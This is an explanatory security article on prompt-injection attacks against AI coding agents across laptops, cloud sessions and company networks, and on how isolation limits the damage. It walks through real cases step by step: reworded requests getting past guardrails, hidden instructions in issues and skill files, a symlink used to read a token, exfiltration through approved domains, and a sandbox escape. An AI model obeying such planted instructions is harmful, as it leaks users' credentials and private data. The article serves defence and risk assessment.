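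Two safeguards remained. The model was likely to refuse to print anything that looked like a key, and GitHub hides text that matches the format of known keys. Microsoft's researchers got past both by presenting the task as a compliance review and asking for the key without its recognisable first characters. The attacker could then have the agent post the shortened key as a comment, send it to a website or print it in the job's log, depending on which tools the workflow allowed. Anyone can read the workflow file in a public repository, so an attacker can choose the route in advance. Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May, six days after the report.

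A narrower credential would have limited the damage in these cases but would not have prevented the theft. The agent needs a key for the model, and somebody has to pay for what a thief does with it. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, so that a stolen key exposes only one job, and alerts on unusual use, so that its owner notices sooner. It also recommends the "Rule of Two", which says that a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets through its tools, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. A job that answers public issues must read untrusted text and write to GitHub, so to follow the rule, its owner has to keep every secret out of the agent's reach, including the key for the model.

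In another case, a narrower token would have prevented the whole leak. GitHub's Agentic Workflows let a team describe a build job in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. In *GitLost*, a July 2026 report by the security company Noma, Levi tested a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's text and replied with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi wrote an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned it, and the agent fetched a README from a private repository and posted it as a public comment on the issue. GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but Levi got past them by varying the wording, and the word "Additionally" was enough to change the model's response.

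The agent had access to private repositories, so an outsider without that access could reach them through the agent by writing an issue in the public repository. If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, Levi could still have hijacked the agent, but it would have had nothing private to post. The workflow could have answered most issues with that narrower token.

### RoguePilot, in a hosted development environment

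GitHub Codespaces gives a developer a code editor and a Linux machine in the cloud. The developer is present, as on a laptop, but the machine holds only what GitHub puts there. Orca Security found an attack, which it named RoguePilot, that could take control of a repository when a developer opened a codespace from an issue.

When a developer opens a codespace from an issue, GitHub passes the issue's description to Copilot as its first prompt. Orca hid instructions there in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't show on the page but Copilot reads. The developer could therefore send Copilot a malicious prompt with one click, without seeing it.

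The attacker had also prepared a pull request containing a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. The hidden instructions told Copilot to fetch that pull request, which looked reasonable because the issue mentioned it. The link pointed to a file, outside the project folder, in which Codespaces keeps secrets, including the session's GitHub token. Copilot's rules stopped it from working outside the project folder, but the check did not follow links, so Copilot opened the link as an ordinary project file and read the token.

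The token left the machine through the editor. A JSON file can link to a description of its layout, and the Codespaces editor fetched such links automatically. Copilot created a JSON file with a link that pointed to the attacker's server and included the token, and the editor sent the token there when it fetched the link. Copilot did not have to run a network command, so an approval prompt for such commands would not have caught the theft.

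The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched the flaw after Orca's private report.

The stolen token usually covered only one repository, but it allowed a takeover because it could write to that repository as well as read it. A read-only token would have limited the attack to leaking code, which does almost no harm if the repository is public. But developers use codespaces to change and push code, so they would need to get write access another way, perhaps by confirming each push. Orca recommends tokens with a smaller scope and shorter life. It also asks vendors to stop feeding issue text to agents automatically, stop following links out of the project folder, and restrict automatic downloads. Any one of these last three changes would have stopped this attack without making pushes harder.

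### One vendor, many customers

When the vendor runs the machines, a mistake in its set-up code can affect every customer, whereas a weak setting on one laptop puts one developer at risk. The Codex branch-name flaw was such a mistake. OpenAI's code built the vulnerable command, and customers could not see or change it. They could only limit which repositories Codex could reach.

Having a single operator also makes repairs faster. OpenAI could change its servers a week after the report, and cloud customers did not have to install anything. With GitSpawn, developers had to update the agents on their laptops themselves, if a fix existed.

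Agents in build jobs have the drawbacks of both. The vendor writes the code, but the customer's workflow file may keep the agent on an older version, so the customer has to learn about a flaw before acting on it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Guan received $100 from Anthropic, $500 from GitHub and an undisclosed sum from Google for Comment and Control, but none of them published an advisory or an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. Security teams often rely on that register to find out which software needs updating, so customers still running older versions had little chance of hearing about the flaw from the vendors.

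A vendor's set-up instructions can also spread a security mistake to its users. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on the build jobs of Google's own Gemini CLI project. A public issue led the agent to run commands on the build machine, where it found a file with credentials for a Google Cloud service account (an account for programs). That account could impersonate other service accounts, one of which could edit nearly everything in the cloud project. Google replied that the project was a sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI issues, which limits what the attack would have achieved there. But the excessive permission to impersonate other accounts came from the set-up script that Google recommended to other users of its build action. Companies that followed the instructions may have given the same permission to an account in a project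 that holds much more. Correcting the script does not by itself withdraw permissions already granted. A narrower permission would have contained most of this attack, because the attacker could have done only what the first account allowed.

The vendors' own repositories have been vulnerable more than once. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Novee found the flaws in those repositories with default settings, and that a single untrusted issue could start the attack. If the companies that make these agents have trouble setting them up safely, their customers probably do too.

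Customers of a cloud service may also share physical servers, separated by virtual machines or containers. They depend on the vendor to maintain that separation, because a flaw in it could let one customer's hijacked agent reach another customer's session. None of the attacks described here did this. SecurityWeek mentions movement between companies in connection with the Codex flaw, but the route is a repository that people from several companies use. The known attacks have succeeded through shared code and excessive permissions.

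An attack could also spread from the cloud back to laptops through a compromised vendor. In November 2026, the security company Depi published a chain of steps that began with an issue in OpenAI's public Codex repository and led towards the official Codex package on npm, which users download millions of times a month. Antipov (2026) reports in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a Russian account of the research, that OpenAI used Codex in a build job to label new issues, and that the job accepted issues from any user. The text of Depi's issue made the agent run shell commands. From inside Codex's sandbox, the commands used a debugging channel in a shared temporary folder to read the memory of the program that controlled the build job. That memory contained two GitHub tokens that were not in the agent's environment.

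Depi planned to use the tokens to plant a file in the cache, where GitHub keeps reusable files between build jobs. A more privileged job would load the file and run it. A fake release would then let the attacker reach npm's trusted publishing, which accepts packages from an approved build job without a permanent password. The attacker could therefore have published a package by controlling the right job, without stealing a publishing token.

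Depi carried out only part of the chain. It ran commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, but it did not publish a malicious version of Codex. Its sandbox escape used a setting that let the agent write files, but OpenAI's public configuration allowed only reading. GitHub had also restricted cache writes in June 2026 for jobs started by untrusted events, so the middle of the chain depended on the job's exact permissions. Narrower permissions help here because a job that cannot write to the cache cannot pass a poisoned file to a more powerful job.

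OpenAI fixed the configuration and paid Depi an initial $1,000. It also replaced the agent in that job with a plain request to a model that has no tools for running commands. The job didn't need those tools, because labelling an issue only requires reading text and choosing a label.

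## What changes with virtual machines, company-run sandboxes and private network links?

Many set-ups fall between a bare laptop and a vendor's closed cloud. A developer may run the agent in a virtual machine on the laptop or give it a remote machine of its own. A company may run a vendor's agent sessions on its own servers or connect the vendor's machines to its internal network. Each arrangement puts some assets out of a hijacked agent's reach, but most also bring some back, usually because the agent needs them for its work.

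### Containers and virtual machines on the laptop

The sandboxes built into coding agents restrict individual commands, and several leave most of the disk readable. For stronger isolation, a developer can run the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds only the project. SSH keys, cloud logins, the browser profile and other projects then stay outside unless the developer shares them.

A container uses the host's kernel, as a sandboxed command does, so an attacker who can exploit a flaw in that kernel can get out. A virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel also needs to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the host. The hypervisor handles far fewer kinds of request than a kernel does, so there is less to attack.

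Pillar Security analysed 14 sandboxes for coding agents and sorted them into tiers, three of which differ mainly in the kernel that the agent's commands use:

| Kind of sandbox | Kernel that handles the commands | What an attacker must break to get out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel | Daytona, which starts in about 90 milliseconds |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, a program that intercepts requests before they reach the host's kernel | gVisor | Modal, which runs more than 20,000 containers this way |
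| MicroVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly | Its own | The hypervisor | E2B, which starts in about 150 milliseconds |

A developer would hardly notice the extra 60 milliseconds, so start-up time is a poor reason to choose a plain container.

A container's isolation can also fail without a kernel flaw. Developers sometimes share Docker's control socket with a container so that the agent inside can build and start other containers. This can give the agent access to the host's whole disk, as on a bare laptop. A virtual machine avoids the problem by running its own Docker service, so even the most powerful container the agent can start is still inside the virtual machine.

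A developer writing on Docker's blog argues that sharing a kernel was fine when people wrote and reviewed the code they put in containers, and that coding agents break this assumption. Docker sells the alternative, microVMs, but it has also changed its own product. *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety*, a Docker post, described a preview and listed microVM isolation as future work. Docker now runs Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Kiro in microVMs.

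Other tools keep the host's kernel and add stricter rules. One of them, nono, uses Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a process can reach for as long as it runs (Help Net Security, *Nono*, 2026). According to Vaughan's *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026), NVIDIA's OpenShell fixes its file and process rules when it creates the sandbox but lets a security team change the network rules while agents are working. Kudelski Security's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares these two with Docker Sandboxes and a fourth tool, Microsandbox, so a buyer comparing "sandboxes" is choosing between quite different mechanisms.

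How well a sandbox protects a company also depends on the secrets inside it and the network access it allows. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a test of four sandboxes, two of them TNG's own, on a fake app with a `.env` file full of API keys. None blocked all six kinds of attack, though each did better than no sandbox. A sandbox that contains the project usually contains the project's secrets too. Starknet's guide for developers adds that a container has unrestricted network access by default, so a hijacked agent can send those secrets out or contact other devices on the local network. In Starknet's experience, telling the agent never to read `.env` doesn't help much because it eventually does.

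Two tools that each look safe can also do harm together inside an isolated environment. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes one tool that checks configuration files but has no network access, and another that posts reports to a team's web address but may not read credential files. An agent can have the first write the contents of `.env` into a report and the second send it. In the paper's tests, three of Google's Gemini Flash models completed such chains in 73% to 85% of attempts, and five scanners that inspect tools one at a time flagged nothing. A virtual machine would not stop this attack, because the secret and the network connection are both inside it.

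Shah and Kathrotia's defence gives each tool short-lived access to only the files and hosts it has declared, and tracks where secret data goes. It cut the attacks' success rate to 0.8% or less, while agents still solved 98% of ordinary tasks. It relies on the host's kernel to enforce the limits, so it would fail against an attacker who could exploit that kernel. A virtual machine protects against that, and a developer can run the defence inside one.

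An agent can also escape the virtual machine through a shared project folder. If it can write to the developer's own copy of the project, it can add a Git hook or change a build script, which the developer may later run on the laptop, outside the virtual machine. The developer on Docker's blog admits to reviewing outcomes rather than individual file changes, and would not have noticed an altered hook. Giving the agent a separate clone and taking back its work as a branch keeps the hook out, because Git does not copy hooks between repositories. Someone still has to review changes to the build script.

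*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that leave the harness of Claude Code, Codex or Pi on the laptop and run every command in a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can access only the folders and hosts that the developer allows. Anthropic arrived at much the same division in Claude Cowork.

### Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic built Cowork for office workers, who usually can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so it wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, where the only files from the laptop are in the folder the user chose and a `.claude` settings folder. The user's login credentials stay in the laptop's keychain, the operating system's password store. The virtual machine receives a token with fewer permissions for each session, and revoking it does not affect the user's own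 login.

A hijacked agent can still damage the chosen folder, so Cowork lets users make a shared folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Anthropic also advises following symbolic links before checking whether a path is allowed, because a link inside a shared folder can point outside it. The RoguePilot attack used such a link to get Copilot to read a token.

Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in this design. Four depend on the virtual machine's kernel. The other two operate outside it and would still work even if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

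Anthropic has since moved local tool servers from the virtual machine to the laptop. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to connect to programs on the laptop, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which ones to permit. A hijacked agent that can call one of these servers can therefore affect things the virtual machine would have kept out of its reach.

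### How files left Cowork through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only a short list of approved domains. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could get files out anyway.

In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document of the kind people share on forums. The document looks like a Skill, a file of task instructions for Claude, but it hides the attacker's instructions in tightly spaced, one-point white type on a white background. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the property files with the Skill, Claude reads the hidden text and follows it.

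The hidden text contains instructions for Claude to send the largest available file to Anthropic's file upload service, and includes an API key for the request. The key belongs to the attacker, so the service stores the file in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it. In the demonstration, the file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

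The network filter let the request through because `api.anthropic.com` was an approved destination. Keeping the user's credentials in the keychain did not help, because the attacker had supplied one. A stronger hypervisor would not have helped either, since nothing had escaped from the virtual machine.

PromptArmor ran this version against Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, sent out customer records by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious integration guide. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged the report but did not fix the problem. Anthropic had advised Cowork's users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions, which PromptArmor thought was unfair to ask of people who are not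 programmers.

Anthropic then put a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This one decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the agent's behalf. Anthropic could not do this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other customer. A proxy inside the virtual machine is presumably easier to attack than one outside it, so an agent that gains full control of the machine may be able to bypass the check.

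Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain allows every function behind it. This also applies to a code host where anyone can open a public repository. Anthropic adds that the established components, including the hypervisor, did not fail in any of its products, but that the filter it had written itself did.

A network rule can limit programs and request types as well as domains. Vaughan's sample policy for OpenShell lets one program contact GitHub's API, using only the request types meant for reading. OpenAI likewise advised Codex cloud customers to allow only the domains and methods they needed. Allowing only read requests blocks uploads, but a program can still hide a short secret in the URL of a read request. This restriction would not have worked for Cowork, which has to send text to the model, so Anthropic had to check whose key the request carried.

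### A remote machine of one's own

Some developers give their agents a separate computer and connect to it from a laptop or phone. A post on domenic.me, a developer's personal blog, describes a Linux virtual machine on an always-on home desktop. Agents work there with administrator rights and with approvals and sandboxes switched off. A GitHub login on the machine lets them open pull requests and follow test runs.

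This keeps the agents away from the laptop's files, and the developer can rebuild the machine if an agent wrecks it, because finished work is on GitHub. But the agents still have the GitHub login and the projects' `.env` files, which the developer wanted available from every device. The blog acknowledges that an agent could delete repositories, upload secrets or reply to issues under the developer's name. It reports a milder mishap, in which an agent merged a pull request before the developer had reviewed it.

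The developer accepts the risk because the agents seem well aligned so far. This gives some reassurance about misbehaviour, but not about prompt injection. A GitHub token limited to a few repositories would reduce the loss, but the developer has not found it worth the trouble.

The connections between the machines weaken the separation further. The developer joined them with Tailscale's VPN, turned on its remote login for all of them, and switched off repeated sign-in checks and key expiry. Agents on the virtual machine can therefore fetch files from the laptop. An attacker who hijacked one could move on to the computers the virtual machine was meant to protect. Enabling remote login only on the virtual machine, which the blog mentions as an option, would close that route. The developer also syncs agent instructions to every computer through a private GitHub repository. An agent with the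 GitHub login could edit them there, and the laptop would load the changes at the next sync.

A remote machine kept for months instead of rebuilt for each task collects logins, old projects and forgotten settings, much as a laptop does. *Cloud agents*, from the hosting company Railway, describes a virtual machine that can be kept this way, where developers using Claude Code, Codex or Grok can reconnect and find their work in place. To sign the agent in to its model, Railway copies the developer's login from the laptop, for example from Codex's `auth.json`. It keeps the login out of disk images and environment variables, which prevents some accidental leaks, but a hijacked agent on the machine could presumably still read it.

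Companies can provide such machines centrally. Coder (2026), which sells software for this, argues that regulated organisations cannot send code, secrets or build results to someone else's cloud. In July it urged OpenAI to let customers run Codex's agents on their own infrastructure, as Cursor does. Coder would profit from this change, but a bank's regulator may well agree with Coder.

A remote machine's network access depends on how its owner connects it. By default, a GitHub codespace can reach the whole public internet but no private network. According to GitHub's *Connecting to a private network*, a developer can add a VPN or use the laptop as a gateway. The gateway restores some of the network access that an agent lost by moving off the laptop.

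### A vendor's agent on the company's servers

In a self-hosted environment, Claude Code sessions run on the customer's servers. Anthropic thinks most teams are better off with its own machines, and Anthropic tells those who self-host to assign engineers to the upkeep. Companies mainly do it so that sessions can reach internal services, use the company's own tools and keep copies of the code on machines the company controls. In exchange, they take over most of the protections that a vendor's cloud session comes with, as Anthropic makes clear:

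| Protection | Anthropic's machines | Self-hosted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between sessions | A virtual machine for each session | The customer must run each session in a fresh container or virtual machine and destroy it afterwards |
| Outbound network | Limited by default | The customer must restrict it |
| GitHub credential | A proxy attaches it outside the machine | The customer supplies one or turns on Anthropic's proxy |

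The customer must also consider who can give the agent instructions. Anthropic doesn't offer access control for individual environments, so any member of the customer's Anthropic organisation can start a session in any of them. If the customer connects Slack channels to an environment, by default anyone in that Slack workspace can start a session there, even without a Claude account. Anthropic advises customers to assume that all these people can run code on the server, and not to put anything on it that any of them isn't allowed to read.

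A company server may also hold a cloud login that neither a laptop nor Anthropic's machine offers. Cloud providers give each rented server an identity with permissions, and a program on the server, including a hijacked agent, can get that identity's login by sending a request to a fixed internal address called the metadata endpoint. Rules on the surrounding network don't intercept this request, so Anthropic tells customers to block it inside the container and to give the server's identity as few permissions as possible.

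Another secret lets a server collect sessions from Anthropic's queue. In a fixed group of servers, every server stores a copy that session code can read. Someone who stole it could register their own machine and receive colleagues' sessions. Anthropic recommends keeping the secret on a separate computer that never runs user code and that gives each new server a single-use pass.

By default, each container serves one session. Anthropic's sample configurations for Kubernetes and Docker Compose allow four at once, which saves resources but lets sessions share a machine. A server works for one owner at a time, so different people's code normally doesn't mix. But an agent in Slack counts as one owner no matter who messages it, so code from different people can mix there.

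Project settings remain a danger. Claude Code scans a repository's committed settings for any that would allow access outside the session's folder or switch off the sandbox, but by default it only logs what it finds and starts the session. The scan does not cover hooks or the list of tool servers, so a malicious hook in a repository could run inside the company's network.

To let sessions push code, the customer can create a short-lived token for each one or turn on Anthropic's GitHub proxy, which is off by default, works only with github.com and allows one session per server process. Neither helps if a session can read an administrator's GitHub token on the server, because the agent can then use it to access GitHub directly.

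Shell commands run without approval in these sessions, so the outbound rules are important, but Anthropic's software cannot check whether the customer has set any. The rules must allow `api.anthropic.com`, so a firewall that checks only host names would also allow an upload to that host with an attacker's API key, as Cowork's filter did.

### A cloud session on the company's private network

A company can leave the agent on the vendor's machine and connect that machine to the company's internal network, so the agent can use the real test database. Namespace, which rents out remote development machines, says that without such a connection, developers end up imitating internal services or testing against a reduced copy.

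OpenAI's new Codex Cloud offers private network links through Tailscale. The customer creates a key in Tailscale's console and pastes it into the Codex environment. OpenAI requires the key to be reusable, so that each new task's machine can join the network, and ephemeral, so that Tailscale removes machines after they go offline. By default, Tailscale lets every device on the network contact every other, and this includes the Codex machines.

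Tailscale recommends putting a label, such as `tag:codex`, on the key so that Codex's machines join under their own identity and do not inherit the access of the employee who made the key. The company also labels its internal services and writes rules for which ones Codex may use. Tailscale also advises setting an expiry date on the key and turning on connection logs, which only its more expensive plans include.

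The label doesn't restrict access by itself, because the standard rule also covers labelled devices. Indent, another maker of cloud agents, writes in its setup guide that its machines can't reach anything until a rule names their label, but this is true only if the company using them has removed the standard rule.

Codex's connection carries web traffic and, through a proxy, other TCP connections, such as those most databases use. It does not support SSH, and other devices cannot open connections to Codex's machine. A hijacked agent therefore can't log in to a server over SSH, but it could query an internal web tool or a database that the rules let it reach.

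A thief with a reusable key could add their own devices to the network until the key expired. Capy instead creates a separate key for each machine, which expires after five minutes. It stores the key where only the administrator account can read it and keeps it out of saved snapshots. Tembo uses single-use keys and connects a session only when a task needs the private network. But the agent makes that connection itself, so a hijacked agent could probably make it too. Tailscale has also released the opposite arrangement, user-identity provisioning, which xAI's Grok Bot already uses. An agent's device joins the network under its user's identity, so it could ordinarily reach whatever that person can.

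A private network link removes much of the protection that a throwaway machine gave. Some internal services accept any request from inside the network, so they would now accept the agent's. A colleague's compromised test server could also send the agent false error messages, which the machine's isolation had prevented. If the session can also read public issues and contact outside sites, a stranger can post instructions that lead the agent to collect internal data and send it to a site the stranger chooses. The company can prevent this by allowing only the one or two internal services a task needs, or by giving sessions that use the link no other network access.

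### Sandboxes that move between laptop and cloud

Moving work between local and remote agents is also getting easier. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (September 2026) reported on a service that runs Docker's microVM sandboxes on Docker's own infrastructure. Developers use the same commands as on their own computers and can move work from there to the cloud.

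The agent runs inside the same kind of microVM in both places, but what surrounds the microVM changes. On a laptop, an agent that broke out could reach the developer's home directory and the office network. In Docker's cloud, it could reach Docker's systems and possibly other customers' work. Moving to the cloud therefore protects the developer's other files better, but it gives the project and any secrets in the sandbox to a company that did not hold them before. The agent will usually lose access to internal services it could contact over the laptop's VPN, until someone adds a private link so that tests relying on those services pass again. If the move copies the sandbox's disk, it also copies any malicious package or altered instruction file that the agent picked up on the laptop.

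## How much damage does the same attack do in each place?

Ines, a fictional developer, maintains the order service of an online shop. She asks a coding agent to update a payment library and run the tests. The project contains a setup guide that a colleague copied from the internet, and an attacker has planted an instruction in it to collect all credentials on the machine and upload them to an Amazon storage account the attacker rents. The agent reads the guide and follows the planted instruction.

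The agent could be running in any of four setups. In the first, it runs on Ines's Linux laptop without a sandbox, and she lets it run commands without asking. In the second, it runs on her laptop with a command sandbox like Claude Code's turned on at its default settings. In the third, it runs in a vendor's cloud session that can contact only approved domains. In the fourth, the company has connected that cloud session to its internal network. The counts and lifetimes below are illustrative, but the access rules follow those of real products.

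| | Laptop, no sandbox | Laptop, sandbox at defaults | Cloud, limited network | Cloud on the company network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | 15 credentials, 4 projects | 15 credentials, 4 projects | 2 credentials, 1 project | 4 credentials, 1 project, 2 internal services |
| Can leave | Everything it reads | Nothing, unless a classifier or Ines allows the upload | Everything it reads, through Amazon's approved domain | Everything it reads, including internal data |
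| Persists | Scheduled jobs, startup files, hooks, changes to any project | Changes to the project folder | The pushed branch and the conversation | The pushed branch, the conversation and any changed internal data |
| Reached next | Servers, cloud account, npm packages, company VPN | The same, but only if the credentials got out | Payment test service, build jobs that run the branch | The same, plus the test database and internal wiki |
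| To revoke | 15 | 15 or none, depending on whether the upload succeeded | 1, and end the session | 3, and end the session |

The sandbox on the laptop hardly changes what the agent can read. It prevents the theft by blocking the upload, because its list of allowed hosts starts empty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that auto mode has become Claude Code's default permission mode, so a classifier now usually decides whether to allow a new host. If the classifier approves the upload, Ines loses all 15 credentials. Cursor's default sandbox would allow an upload to storage rented from Google without anyone's approval.

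The stolen credentials could also leak later. The agent is allowed to write to the project folder, so it could save them in a test file. If Ines commits that file without noticing and pushes it to a public repository, anyone can read them.

In the cloud session, the upload to Amazon succeeds without any approval, so the session is worse than the sandboxed laptop at keeping data in. But it holds much less that an attacker could steal. It has the payment company's test key, which Ines stored as a readable variable, and a temporary credential that lets the session push to GitHub. Storing the payment key as a network secret would have stopped the agent from copying it, and leaving Amazon off the list of allowed domains would have blocked this upload.

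Connecting the session to the company network also gives the agent access to a test database, its password, and an internal wiki that accepts any request from inside the network. The agent needs no password to copy the wiki's pages to the attacker's storage. The example also assumes that commands can read the key that joins the machine to the network, which would let the attacker reconnect after the session ends.

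### Cleaning up after the hijack

The table lists the credentials the company has to deal with. The lifetimes are again illustrative. The payment key and the database password are also among the six keys in the `.env` files on Ines's laptop.

| Credential | Number | Lifetime if nobody revokes it | Exposed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | 2 | No expiry | Laptop |
| Amazon login | 1 | 8 hours | Laptop |
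| npm publishing token | 1 | 90 days | Laptop |
| GitHub token in an environment variable | 1 | 60 days | Laptop |
| Keys in `.env` files | 6 | No expiry | Laptop |
| Browser sessions | 4 | 30 days | Laptop |
| Payment test key | 1 | No expiry | Both cloud sessions |
| Session's GitHub credential | 1 | End of the session | Both cloud sessions |
| Test database password | 1 | No expiry | Cloud on the company network |
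| Network join key | 1 | 90 days | Cloud on the company network |

On the unsandboxed laptop, Ines should revoke the credentials from a different computer. A scheduled job like those in the tests by Liu and colleagues may still be running the attacker's code after the agent stops, and that code can steal any new keys she puts on the laptop. Reinstalling the operating system is safer than hunting for everything the agent changed. She should also check the other three projects, since the agent could have altered them.

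Short login lifetimes help less than the table suggests. An Amazon login that expires in eight hours gives the attacker eight hours to copy data, and perhaps to create a new access key that doesn't expire. The company has to look for new keys and accounts as well as cancel the old login. The same applies to GitHub and any other service where an attacker can use a stolen login to create new credentials.

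After the cloud hijack, Ines ends the session, replaces the payment key and reviews the branch the agent pushed. She has no machine to clean, but she does have to remove the poisoned guide from the repository, or the next session will read the same instruction. If the branch changed a script that a build job has already run, she has to treat that job's secrets as stolen too.

If the session was connected to the company network, somebody also has to check what the agent did to the database and which wiki pages it opened. If the company did not turn on connection logs, it may never find out. It should then assume that the attacker has everything the network rules allowed the session to read.

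It can be hard to tell whether an attack sent any data out. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A record of the cloud session contacting Amazon would look much like an ordinary package download. Stronger isolation can make detection harder. When Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine, the security software that companies run on employees' laptops could no longer monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. Unless Ines can establish that the sandbox refused the upload, she should replace all 15 credentials.

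### How often agents follow planted instructions

Agents often ignore planted instructions. Published success rates for these attacks range from about 0.1% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the attacker and what the researchers counted as success.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that single attempts to attack its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. When the attacker made 100 attempts and learned from earlier failures, the chance that at least one worked was 5–6%. Using that figure for a single session would greatly overstate the risk. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 9.5% of the time. The measured rate is lower, perhaps because a model that resists one version of an attack tends to resist similar ones, or because Anthropic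 rounded the 0.1% figure.

The September system card for Fable 5.1 reports a newer Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In the coding scenarios, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.3%. Among other companies' leading models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most fell between 24% and 53%.

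A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Gray Swan therefore also trained automated attackers on 40 coding scenarios and gave them 200 attempts at each one. Anthropic reports the results for Fable 5.1 with and without probes, which are checks that inspect a tool's output for planted instructions before the model acts on it:

| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
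|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Older version | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Newer version | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Newer version | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Unlike most real attackers, these ones practised on the same scenarios that Gray Swan used for the test, and nobody was there to notice repeated failures. But the results also show that good test results can quickly become outdated. In February, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test. The newer attacker succeeded in every scenario against the later Claude Opus 5.

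Anthropic also has newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1.

The software around the model also affects the result. In the Fable 5.1 tests, a filter meant to block hacking misuse diverted many requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Without probes, all the newer attacker's successes came from Opus 4.8's answers. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) compared the same models in different agents. Attacks got past Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 13.5% of cases in one agent and 22.0% in OpenHands, which relies on the model's own training for protection. For GLM-4.7, the share of attacks that led directly to execution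 rose from 2.4% to 27.1%.

### The skill-file study

The highest rates come from a study of skill files, the task instructions that developers often download from public collections. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write an innocent description of each of 471 real Linux attack commands. They put each command in a skill file as a mandatory "preflight" step, then asked an agent to build a small web app.

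Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, fell for the attack in 95.5–96.1% of runs, and Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus, in 71.6–74.0%. Each range reflects two ways of counting borderline runs. Qwen Code had many more of these runs. It often mentioned the preflight step and then continued with the web app without saying whether it would run the command.

The researchers counted a run as a success if the agent said it would run the command. They confirmed that the command ran in only one of 5,629 completed runs. They attribute this to the test set-up, which stopped each agent after 120 seconds and restricted what it could write. The agents also approved all their own actions, so the test included no developer who could refuse a request. The rates therefore measure how readily these agents agree to an attack, and give little information about the damage it would do.

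The two agents differed most on commands that send data out, the kind that matters to Ines. Gemini CLI agreed to these in 95.5% of runs and Qwen Code in 38.5%. Qwen Code sometimes declined because the command had nothing to do with building a web app, even when it had not recognised an attack. The agents explicitly recognised the danger in less than 2% of all runs.

None of these studies compares developer machines with cloud sessions. Yang and colleagues ran each test in a temporary folder. Fu and colleagues, who tested false error messages from a colleague's server, used isolated environments with fake credentials and let data go only to addresses they controlled. These precautions are sensible, but they remove the differences between a laptop and a cloud session. I found no published experiment that runs the same attack in both. Such an experiment would need to use the same model, agent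 software and poisoned file in both places, and count what actually got out.

### An estimate of the expected loss

Without such an experiment, a company can still make a rough estimate:

expected loss = number of sessions × chance of hijack per session × loss per hijack

The chance of hijack per session depends on the chance that the session reads a planted instruction and the chance that the agent then follows it. Published success rates cover only the second, and there is little evidence on the first. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 98,380 shared skills that confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious. Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 skills that found critical security problems in 13.4%, but that is a broader category than deliberate attacks. Neither figure covers issues, web pages or error messages.

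Suppose Ines's company has 40 developers who each start 250 sessions a year, or 10,000 in total. Suppose also that one session in 100 reads a planted instruction and that the agent follows it 2% of the time, which is close to the older Gray Swan attacker's success rate with probes on. Each session then has a 0.02% chance of being hijacked, so the company has two hijacks a year on average.

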